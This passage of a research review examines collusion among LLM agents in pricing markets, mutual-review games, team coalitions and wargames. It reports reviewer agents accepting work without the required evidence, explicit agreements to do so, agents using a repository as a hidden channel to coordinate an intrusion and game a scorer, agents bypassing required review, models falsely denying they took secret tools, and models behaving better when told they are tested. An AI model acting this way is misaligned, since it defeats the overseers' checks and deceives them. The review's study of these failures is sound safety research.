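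*Institutional AI* combined penalties with public rules. A program checked the firms' quantities each round for signs of market division. It first warned firms, then fined them 35%, 75% or 100% of their profit for the round, and suspended them as a last resort. Firms could return to good standing by changing their behaviour, and each agent's prompt included its current status.

A fine deters a firm if its size times the chance of paying it is at least the gain from colluding. In Lin and colleagues' example, dividing the market raised a firm's profit by about 356 per round, to 1,800. A fine of 35% of that profit, or 630, removes the gain if the firm expects to pay it in at least 57% of rounds. A fine of the full 1,800 removes the gain if the firm expects to pay it in at least about 20% of rounds.

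Severe market division occurred in 5.6% of runs with enforcement, compared with 44% under the written ban. The average level of division fell for all three models and all three mixed pairs. But the agents did not comply from the start, and the program issued 427 fines and acted in 81 of the 90 runs.

The study measured success by how much each firm specialised and how concentrated each market was, the same signs the program used to decide whom to penalise. Firms could have avoided many of the fines by each making both goods while keeping total output low, which would also raise prices. Total profits were 16% lower than with no rules, but the fines probably account for part of that difference. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices. Garra's hidden penalty is better evidence that lower profits alone can change an agent's behaviour.

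Outside a simulation, someone has to decide whom to penalise. Idowu and colleagues point out that collusion can be very hard to trace to a particular agent, and that a developer could replace a penalised agent with a slightly modified copy. Fining the firm that uses the agent avoids both problems, if the law holds that firm responsible.

### When there is no agreement to prosecute

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, requires an agreement among competitors. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that this requirement still applies when software carries out the agreement. If two sellers' agents independently learn to keep prices high, customers may pay as much as they would under a cartel, but there may be no agreement to prosecute.

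In *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech on 14 May 2026, Glad, the acting head of criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, argued that the department's investigative methods are already suited to cases involving pricing algorithms. According to Hogan Lovells' *DOJ antitrust official lays out criminal enforcement playbook for algorithmic pricing cases*, the department will investigate pricing systems that depend on competitors' confidential data, including those built on language models. If competing firms use a system they know was trained on such data, prosecutors can treat this as a "meeting of the minds". MLex (2026) quotes Glad as saying that the move to machine-assisted conversations "does not change who is accountable".

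The department has taken a broad view in civil cases too, arguing that exchanging information can violate Section 1 even without proof of an agreement to fix prices (Arnold & Porter, *Antitrust Agency Insights*, 2026).

These theories fit firms that knowingly share data or use a common system, but they don't clearly cover separate agents that only watch each other's public prices, as in most of the experiments here. Some of the simulated vending-machine operators emailed one another to set a minimum price, which looks much more like an ordinary cartel. But Section 1 also requires intent, which could be hard to show if the owners only told their agents to maximise profit.

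State law has gone further on shared software. Cooley's *Navigating Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Software* (2026) describes a California law, in force since 1 January 2026, that prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to fix prices or restrain trade. That provision still requires an agreement. Federal guidance may also change. LexBlog reports that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission invited comments until 24 April 2026 on topics that might need new guidance, such as algorithmic pricing.

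Keppo and colleagues argue that their data experiment supports the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, which restricted the use of competitors' non-public information in pricing software. But the experiment hid past prices from only one seller, while the settlement concerned private information that competitors supplied to a common system. Without that information, agents could still see posted prices, and the agents that Fish and colleagues tested kept prices high with no other information about their rivals.

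## Do agents that should check or compete with each other collude instead?

Competition between sellers protects customers, and review by a second agent protects people who rely on the first agent's work. Both safeguards can fail when the agents collude. The agents in the pricing experiments were rivals, but collusion can also arise between reviewers who have no reason to harm anyone.

### A rule that only a rejection can satisfy

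Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, had two agents work side by side for ten episodes. In each episode, each agent does its own task, such as deciding whether a short program has a bug, and a log records every step it takes. The agents then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only after receiving the other's complete log.

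The log never arrives because it typically runs from 3,000 to 17,000 characters, and an agent can send only about 1,000 characters per episode. The rule therefore requires the checking agent to reject the work. But a verdict earns 10 points whenever it matches whether the work was correct, with or without a log. If the other agent is right with probability p, accepting without the log earns 10p points on average, and rejecting earns 10(1 − p).

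*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured p at about 0.87 for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. At that value, accepting earns 8.7 points and following the rule earns 1.3. But the prompt tells agents to maximise their reward "while complying with the current verdict policy", so the rule should come first.

Across ten models, both agents accepted without seeing the logs at least once in 93.6% of runs. On ten of the task sequences, Luo and colleagues found that the share of episodes in which this happened ranged from 14% for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks and still colluded in 82% of episodes. Competence doesn't prevent collusion here, because the more often agents are right, the more they gain by accepting without looking.

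### How accepting becomes a habit

In the first episode, the Qwen agents all followed the rule. An agent that rejected the other agent's work usually read afterward that its verdict was wrong, because the work was correct. After each episode, the agent wrote a private reflection, which stayed in its memory. After rejecting for the second time, one agent concluded that it should interpret the rule "as needing sufficient evidence", and it accepted in the next episode.

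The chance that an agent would accept for the first time rose from 30% after one rejection was marked wrong in the feedback to 83% after three. Once an agent had accepted and received the reward, it accepted again in the next episode 98% of the time. Every agent had accepted at least once by the sixth episode, and both agents accepted in 97.5% of the episodes after that.

The reflections seem to affect the agents' decisions. In the runs that Shi, Zhang and Yang released, Qwen agents that had been rejecting switched to accepting 63.8% of the time after a reflection that loosened the rule, and 11.4% of the time after one that did not. This is only a correlation, because the same feedback could have caused both the reflection and the switch. The evidence that memory in general matters is stronger, because collusion fell when the researchers limited how much history the agents could see.

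### What keeps the habit going

If the reward creates the habit, stopping the reward might end it. Cahyono (2026) tested this in *Sticky Collusion* with a version of the game that used only code-checking tasks. For each of three models, Cahyono saved the histories of 15 pairs of agents once both agents had accepted for the second time, then continued each history under several conditions. The table shows how often both agents accepted in the next few episodes. In the last four rows, the reward also stopped without notice.

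| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| No private reflections in memory | 66% | 100% | 90% |
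| No reasons for past verdicts in memory | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| No past messages in memory | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| No memory at all | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that never received a reward never colluded, so the reward starts the collusion, but memory can sustain it. Removing the agents' reflections made little difference, even though reflections seem to lead agents to start colluding. By the time both agents have accepted twice, the lesson in their reflections also appears in their messages and in the reasons for their verdicts.

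A smaller test with five GPT-6-Luna pairs suggests that agents kept colluding after the reward stopped because they remembered earning it, not just because they were copying their latest moves. When they could remember only the last two episodes, collusion stopped at once, although one of those episodes had ended with both agents accepting. When they could remember five, both accepted in 24% of the first five episodes without the reward and in none of the next five. With full memory, the rate stayed at 72%.

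Cahyono in effect replaced one agent with a newcomer by wiping its memory, with mixed results. With the reward off, the newcomers never accepted, so no pair colluded, but the remaining agents still accepted in 73% (GPT-6-Luna), 99% (DeepSeek) and 56% (Gemini) of their verdicts. With the reward on, collusion returned within five episodes in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs, compared with 2 and 4 of 15 when both agents were new. DeepSeek pairs always colluded, whether one or both agents were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model.

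Making the rule possible to follow was the most effective remedy that left the agents' memories intact. Cahyono let the agents send complete logs and also planted faults in one agent's work. The agents that had been colluding accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

These rates may overstate how persistent collusion is, because Cahyono studied only pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes. The task also matters. When five GPT-6-Luna pairs searched databases instead of checking code, telling them that the reward had stopped cut collusion to 1 episode in 25. Cahyono also tried the experiment in the pricing market of Fish and colleagues, but new agents there started with prices above the joint-profit level, so there was no honest baseline.

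### Training agents to wait for the evidence

An operator can't always repair the rule, so Luo and colleagues tried to change the agents instead. One obvious approach is to reward correct verdicts in training and add a penalty for accepting faulty work. Suppose that accepting earns 1 if the work is right and −(1 + λ) if it is wrong, while rejecting earns −1 and 1 respectively. Accepting blindly still pays unless the extra penalty λ is at least

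(4p − 2) / (1 − p)

This is about 11 when p is 0.87 and 36 when p is 0.95, so a penalty that works today could stop working as agents become more reliable.

During training, PROVE instead bases the reward for a verdict on the evidence behind it. Without the complete log, rejecting earns 0 and accepting earns −1, whether or not the work was right. With the log, a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one −1. The agents still see the original misleading feedback during the game.

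Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 games of six episodes each, then tested it on ten new sequences of ten episodes. The share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the logs fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. The agents solved 86.5% of their own tasks, compared with 87.0% before training. In a version where the log could be sent, they accepted 92.3% of the time when it arrived, almost exactly as often as before training, so they had not simply learned to reject everything.

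Training also rewarded agents for solving their own tasks. After four rounds of training without this reward, agents solved 80.8% of their tasks, compared with 86.7% with it.

A trained agent mostly followed the rule when paired with an untrained partner, accepting without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts. The partner did not learn from this example and accepted without the log in 69.0% of its verdicts. An operator would therefore need to train every agent whose reviews matter.

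The method also needs a program that can check whether the required evidence arrived. Here the program only had to match text, but many real reviews require judging whether the evidence is good enough. The trained agents handled a reworded rule and different message limits, but nobody has tested whether they would follow an unrelated rule more faithfully.

### Is it collusion if the task can't be done honestly?

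The agents in this game could act honestly by rejecting every summary, but they couldn't earn most of the reward that way. Cahyono considers starting to accept summaries a reasonable adaptation to such a rule, and treats only the persistence of the habit as the problem.

Another reason to hesitate to call this collusion is that accepting in the checking game earns an agent a higher reward whatever its partner does. A seller in a cartel, by contrast, gives up a quick profit because it expects its rival to do the same. Two agents that each simply followed the reward would therefore look exactly like two colluding agents. The experiments support the view that the agents were following the reward, because they kept accepting when paired with partners that always rejected, although GPT-6-Luna and Gemini did so less often than with their old partners.

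Collusion began with an explicit agreement in 5 of the 15 Gemini histories and 4 of the 15 DeepSeek histories. One Gemini agent wrote, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". GPT-6-Luna never made such an agreement or covered for its partner. When an auditor asked whether the complete log had arrived, it answered truthfully all 60 times, even though it had accepted in 50 of those cases and its partner lost 10 points when it told the truth.

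Researchers disagree about what counts as collusion. Foxabbott and colleagues proposed in 2023 that agents collude when they jointly benefit at a victim's expense. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, apply this definition to outcomes, whatever the agents intended. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) argues that the 2023 definition does depend on intention. It considers intention unnecessary, but requires colluders to communicate, explicitly or implicitly.

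Mutual acceptance does enough harm to count as collusion if we judge by outcomes. Before training, Luo and colleagues' agents accepted about four fifths of the faulty work they reviewed without a log. But calling this collusion suggests that the agents conspired and should be separated, when repairing the rule worked better.

Agents' behaviour can still clearly be collusion when their task is impossible. Luo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which agents in an OpenAI security test, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, used a software repository as a shared message board. They then coordinated an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and found that the agents were trying to get the scoring program to pass tasks that had no solution. The agents communicated, acted together and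 harmed an outsider, so their behaviour was collusion under any of these definitions.

Agents can also bypass checks when they gain nothing by doing so. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) gave agents separate tasks and files, and required a reviewer to approve any change to another agent's file. When the reviewer was unavailable, agents changed their own files as a favour to others, bypassing the review. This happened in 58.8% of runs on one benchmark and 95% on another, although the agents shared no reward. On tasks designed so that the obvious favour would cause damage, 43.7% of completed favours harmed an absent team.

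Agents may be lax reviewers even without any interaction. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, reports that reviewer agents usually come from the same model family as the author agent, and that generated reviews tend to praise too much. In the checking game, new agents rejected everything, so their later leniency can be traced to what happened during play.

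### Coalitions inside a team

In a larger team, a few agents may cooperate against the rest. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Colosseum*, using tasks such as dividing up software jobs, scheduling patients or arranging meetings, where the team shares one goal. The agents talk and then choose their actions, and a formula gives the team's score.

The basic measure is regret, the difference between the best possible joint score and the team's actual score. If the best possible score is 50 and the team gets 44, its regret is 6. Poor coordination would also produce regret, so Nakamura and colleagues compare each result with that of a similar team without a private channel. They also calculate how many more points each agent could have earned by changing only its own action. If this averages 1 point for the members of a suspected coalition and 3 points for everyone else,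 the coalition's advantage is 2.

Separately, a language model reads the messages and rates them for collusion from 0 to 5. These ratings agreed with the consensus of human raters about as well as an individual rater did. But the ratings can miss collusion, because agents may be able to hide messages in text that looks innocent.

In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel and left their instructions unchanged. Across 19 models, the collusion rating rose by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition's advantage rose by 0.31 points, but with a wide interval (−0.52 to 1.19). So the private channel changed what agents said, but there is no clear evidence that it affected their actions.

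Even the change in talk may be fairly innocent. The rating rose by a full point or more for only two of the 19 models. In one example of private talk, an agent suggested that the two of them "avoid duplicates and cover more ground", which is ordinary cooperation between colleagues. The experiment also can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel.

GPT-4.1 Mini may be an exception. Its coalitions gained 2.18 points over 50 pairs of runs, but the researchers chose it for this longer test because it had already shown a large effect.

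When the prompt told two agents to maximise their joint reward, the collusion rating rose by at least a point for 15 of the 19 models. Some of these coalitions still achieved little. Two Kimi K2 agents gained no significant advantage even when they moved first, although better actions were available. Nakamura and colleagues call this "collusion on paper". An auditor who read only the messages of such a pair would overestimate the damage, while one who looked only at the actions would miss the attempt to collude.

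### Accepting an unfair advantage

Zeng and Rudzicz let agents choose whether to accept a secret tool, whereas Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a private channel without asking. Four agents play either Liar's Bar, a card game of bluffing, or Cleanup, in which they collect apples and must keep a river clean so that more apples will grow. The experimenters offer one agent the tool, which is either a private channel or a set of strategic hints, and describe it as secret and unfair to the other players. If the agent accepts, it picks a partner, and the tool works only if the partner accepts too.

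Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer, but the private channel became active only 30% of the time and the hints only 3%, mainly because GPT-4.1 often chose Claude as its partner.

The experiments on how agents use the tools involved only four small open models, so they don't show what GPT-4.1 or other large models would do with them. In Liar's Bar, players with a private channel challenged the previous player's claim 30.7% of the time, compared with 97.6% without it, and 73.7% of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other. Their average score rose from 10.33 to 31.80 points per game, while the other players' scores fell from 3.89 to 3.06. The hints told partners not to challenge each other, so they are weaker evidence of a willingness to collude.

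Even when Zeng and Rudzicz removed the mention of the game's designer, eight of the twelve models accepted the private channel at least 96% of the time. This suggests that those models don't accept it merely because they assume that anything the designer offers is within the rules. Explicit ethical concerns reduced acceptance much more, to between 0% and 16% among the larger models.

The wording of the offer also affected newer models. The table shows how often they accepted each tool when it was described as unfair and when it was described in neutral language.

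| Model | Channel, unfair | Channel, neutral | Hints, unfair | Hints, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Zeng and Rudzicz treat refusal as the right answer in every case. That is debatable for the neutral offers, because an agent offered a private channel without any warning may not realise that accepting it is wrong. Still, the results show that a model's refusal of an openly unfair tool is little protection against someone who describes the same tool differently.

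Some agents that had accepted the tool later denied it. After the neutral offers, Zeng and Rudzicz asked each agent to state publicly whether it had taken the tool. When the observer could see only this statement, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied taking the tool, the two OpenAI models sometimes did, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Denials almost disappeared when the observer could check the record. Sonnet 5 also denied accepting most of the fair tools it had taken, so its denials are not specific to collusion.

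## How far can results from simulations be trusted?

Several models refused a secret tool when it was described as unfair but accepted it when the wording was neutral. Results that depend this heavily on wording may still be accurate, but they support some conclusions better than others. A simulated price war, for instance, could support claims about how the tested models behave in that game, how such models will behave once firms use them, or how human sellers behave.

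Claims about only the tested models and game need the least evidence. They require enough runs to separate a pattern from chance, a comparison that isolates the cause, and a record of the exact models and prompts. Tran and Yu's experiment with forced price cuts comes close to this standard for GPT-5.2, although eight sessions is a small sample.

A claim about deployed agents also needs evidence that the behaviour persists under ordinary instructions, with real tools and partners, when the agents have no reason to suspect a test. Two simulated sellers are weak evidence about a marketplace with thousands of agents. Lee and colleagues argue that populations of agents deserve study in their own right, not just as stand-ins for human society. They count a population as a society only if its members pursue their own goals, share rules, decide for themselves and keep interacting in large numbers.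 They judge that no existing system meets all four conditions.

To support a claim about people or states, simulation results need to be compared with how real people or states behave. Payne thinks simulation could be a powerful tool for studying crises if researchers can establish where models do and don't reason like people. Panda and Reddie argue in War on the Rocks that treating games between models as wargames is a "category error", because wargaming is a method for studying how humans think under strategic conditions. In their view, researchers can learn about models from such games, but little about a nuclear conflict that humans control.

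Simulation results need to be checked against human play, and Lamparth and colleagues did this by giving experts and models the same game. GPT-3.5 picked most actions about as often as the experts did, but its simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed, so similar choices alone don't make a simulation trustworthy. *Playing the Adversary*, a June 2026 report from George Mason University's National Security Institute, evaluated an AI system that played Russia against NATO defence attachés in an invented Arctic crisis. The system put realistic pressure on the attachés but modelled leaders' psychology and Russia's strategic culture poorly. Even a perfect match with human players wouldn't establish how states behave, because, as League and Dawson point out, wargames give players a bias toward action that real crises don't.

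### One persona in three layouts

Small design choices can change even the narrowest results. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, May 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of GPT-5.2 agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Every agent's prompt described it as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff. The researchers wrote this description as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table, and ran each version 30 times. The cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower with the bullet list than with the paragraph.

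The format mattered about as much for Claude Haiku 4.5 (77 points), less for Gemini 2.5 Flash (36 points) and hardly at all for DeepSeek V3.2 (1 point), so a researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have missed the problem. Describing the game in moral terms also raised cooperation, while rearranging the layout of the game's history usually changed cooperation by less than 10 points.

The agents' earnings against a programmed partner suggest that interaction widened the gap in cooperation. This partner always cooperates, so an agent earns 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting, and its average earnings depend only on how often it defects. Agents with the table earned 2.00 points more per round than agents with the paragraph, the largest difference possible, so the table agents must have defected almost every time and the paragraph agents almost never. Agents with the bullet list earned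 1.46 points less than those with the table, so they cooperated about 73% of the time. The bullet list therefore lowered cooperation by about 27 percentage points against this partner, compared with 76 when two agents with the bullet list played each other.

This is probably because each defection enters both agents' histories and can provoke another. But a partner that always cooperates may also have made the bullet-list agents more cooperative. Comparing opening moves, which agents choose before any feedback, would show how large the initial gap was.

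Repetition can magnify a small difference in agents' behavior. Suppose two agents play ten rounds using grim trigger, so that one defection ends cooperation for good. If each agent has a 1% chance per round of defecting by accident, both will cooperate throughout in 82% of games (0.99²⁰). If the chance is 5%, this falls to 36% (0.95²⁰). A difference of 4 percentage points in the error rate therefore changes the share of fully cooperative games by 46 points. The gap would be smaller with more forgiving agents.

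### Which differences should matter?

Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network on which 100 agents discussed AI regulation for 15 rounds. The agents' opinions were fixed, and they saw posts only from their direct contacts. In a network with slightly more links between like-minded agents, the share of interactions between agents on the same side rose from 46% to 54%. Showing agents ten recommended posts instead of five raised it from 54% to 57%. The strength of the echo chamber depended on the views of the best-connected agents, but an echo chamber formed in every version.

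The network result is less troubling than the persona result. Real networks differ in how many like-minded people they connect, so a simulation should respond to this difference. Part of the effect is also built in, because agents can react only to posts they see. For these reasons, Ye and colleagues don't count the effect as fragility. Sensitivity to the network limits the claim to certain networks, whereas a result that depends on bullet points may have nothing to do with cooperation.

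One proposal is for researchers to state their claim, list in advance the changes to the simulation that should not affect it, and report the result under each change. Readers could then see whether a claim such as "these agents cooperate" held in every version tested or only in the original, so a result from a single prompt would not pass as a general finding. These tests would not show that the agents resemble people or that deployed models will behave the same way.

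The number of games needed to test every combination grows quickly. Three persona formats, three descriptions of the game and four models, with 30 runs per combination, would take 1,080 games. Ye and colleagues recommend concentrating on the choices most likely to affect the claim. They mostly changed one choice at a time, so their results can't rule out a large combined effect from two changes that each look harmless.

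### Few runs, familiar games and changing models

If an agent never uses nuclear weapons in 20 games, its true rate of use could still be as high as 14% per game, because an agent with that rate would go 20 games without a strike about 5% of the time. League and Dawson write that most of the supposedly analytic wargames they reviewed didn't adequately quantify statistical significance or run enough baseline games. Repetition matters especially with language models. Jensen and colleagues cite earlier work in which running the same crisis prompt again changed the models' decisions.

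Textbook games raise a different problem, because a model may recall the standard answer instead of responding to the incentives. Ye and colleagues, like Payne and Alloui-Cros, used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which appear in many textbooks. When Shao altered a well-known logic puzzle so that recall no longer helped, groups of reasoning agents mostly settled on wrong answers.

Researchers can disguise a game by changing its story and numbers while keeping the incentives the same. If the agents' behaviour changes, they may have been relying on memory of the original game, but the size of the new numbers may also have affected them, as seems to have happened when Tran and Yu changed the currency unit.

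Models change faster than researchers can study them, and a company's next model may behave quite differently from its last. A company can also change a model without renaming it, which makes an exact replication impossible unless the weights are public. The practical remedy is to rerun the experiment on new models, as Fish and colleagues did when they repeated their GPT-4 pricing experiment with GPT-5.2.

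### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognizes it is being tested may behave better than it would in deployment. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Their average answer was 20.7. When he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", the average fell to 7.3. Every model's average fell, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's dropped from 26.8 to nearly zero.

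The sentence also changed which factor influenced the models most. Without it, the war's chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models. Adding it made civilian casualties the largest influence on 12. This happened mainly because success and domestic support had less influence than before. The influence of civilian casualties did not increase in every model.

Chupilkin told the models about the test, so the experiment doesn't show how often models recognise a test without being told. The added sentence mentioned human values, which a model could interpret as a request to be humane. Each model gave single answers without an opponent, so it's unclear whether the effect would grow or fade during a simulated crisis.

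Recognising a game could also make a model more willing to use violence. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent found that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer direct questions about using nuclear weapons. All nine models took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game, in which only one side had nuclear weapons and could win by launching them. A simulation can therefore make a model look more violent than it would be if an official asked it for advice, or more restrained if the model realises that someone is checking its values.

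### When a language model is also the referee

Payne's nuclear game used an ordinary program as its referee, but Rivera and colleagues used another language model, which adds a second feedback loop. The referee interprets the players' written moves, and its account of what happened goes into every player's next prompt. If the referee misreads an event, all the players therefore receive the mistake as fact, whereas a player's misreading begins in only that agent's reasoning.

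*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured how much such rulings vary, using 378 actions from nine games with scripted players. Each player stated an action's chance of success, the referee turned this into a target number, and the roll of a 20-sided die decided the result. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed and changed the referee. In one case, a player gave an action a 60% chance and the die showed 10. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and the roll got a bonus of 2, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely, set a target of 12 and gave no bonus, so the same action failed.

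Epstein then ran the same referees again on the same actions. The table shows how many outcomes changed.

| Referee | Adjusts the rulebook's target | Sets its own target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

In a game with 42 actions, a referee that sets its own targets would change about six outcomes in a typical rerun, compared with one to three when it starts from the rulebook. The reruns took place about six weeks after the first runs, so unannounced changes to the models may explain part of the variation.

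Overall success rates can conceal differences in individual rulings. A panel of four models changed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279, because 24 failures became successes and 16 successes became failures. Epstein measured consistency, not whether the rulings were right. The players were also scripted, so they couldn't react to a changed outcome. In a live game, a changed outcome might alter the players' later moves too.

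*Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin and Riedl, 2026) names five ways wargames that use language models can fail. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Failure mode | How it might look in a game |
|---|---|
| Decision laundering | Officials present a choice they had already made as the simulation's finding |
| Adjudication opacity | Nobody can reconstruct why the referee let an attack succeed |
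| Role collapse | Agents playing rival states begin to reason like a single adviser |
| Escalation through adjudication | The referee describes an ambiguous troop movement as an invasion, and the other side retaliates |
| Failure of strategic imagination | Every run explores the same few familiar moves |

One safeguard is to leave the most important rulings to people. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, describes student wargames in which faculty decide the outcome of large-scale combat and a language model then writes the damage assessments.

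### Wargames as stress tests

Matlin and Riedl argue that no wargame built on language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case (a documented argument that this use is safe). They still recommend wargames for stress-testing agents that could influence such decisions. League and Dawson agree that wargames are an ideal place to see how well decision-making works in a crisis. They argue that if officials are going to consult AI systems, the games need to include those systems.

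A stress test aims only to show that an agent can fail, which is more modest than forecasting. One reckless strike is enough, even if the scenario is unlikely and the game can't measure how often such failures would happen in reality. A game without a failure proves much less, which is why Matlin and Riedl don't accept a wargame as a safety case on its own. Failures also need checking, because a confusing prompt or an odd ruling by the referee may have caused them. A failure is more concerning if it recurs with a different referee and different wording.

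### Evidence from the field

Real markets don't have the artificial rules of a simulation, but researchers can't control them as easily. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available. It inferred which stations had adopted the software from abrupt changes in how they set prices. In markets with two stations, profit margins rose when both adopted the software but not when only one did.

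This pattern suggests that the increase came from how the two stations' pricing interacted, rather than just from better software at each one. It makes the simulated results more plausible by showing that pricing algorithms can weaken competition among real firms. However, firms began using the software years before they could have given pricing decisions to today's language models, and we can't tell from higher margins alone whether the programs punished price cuts.

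Language-model agents have also influenced one another outside simulations. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a report that thousands of agents, apparently OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers to a timed test.
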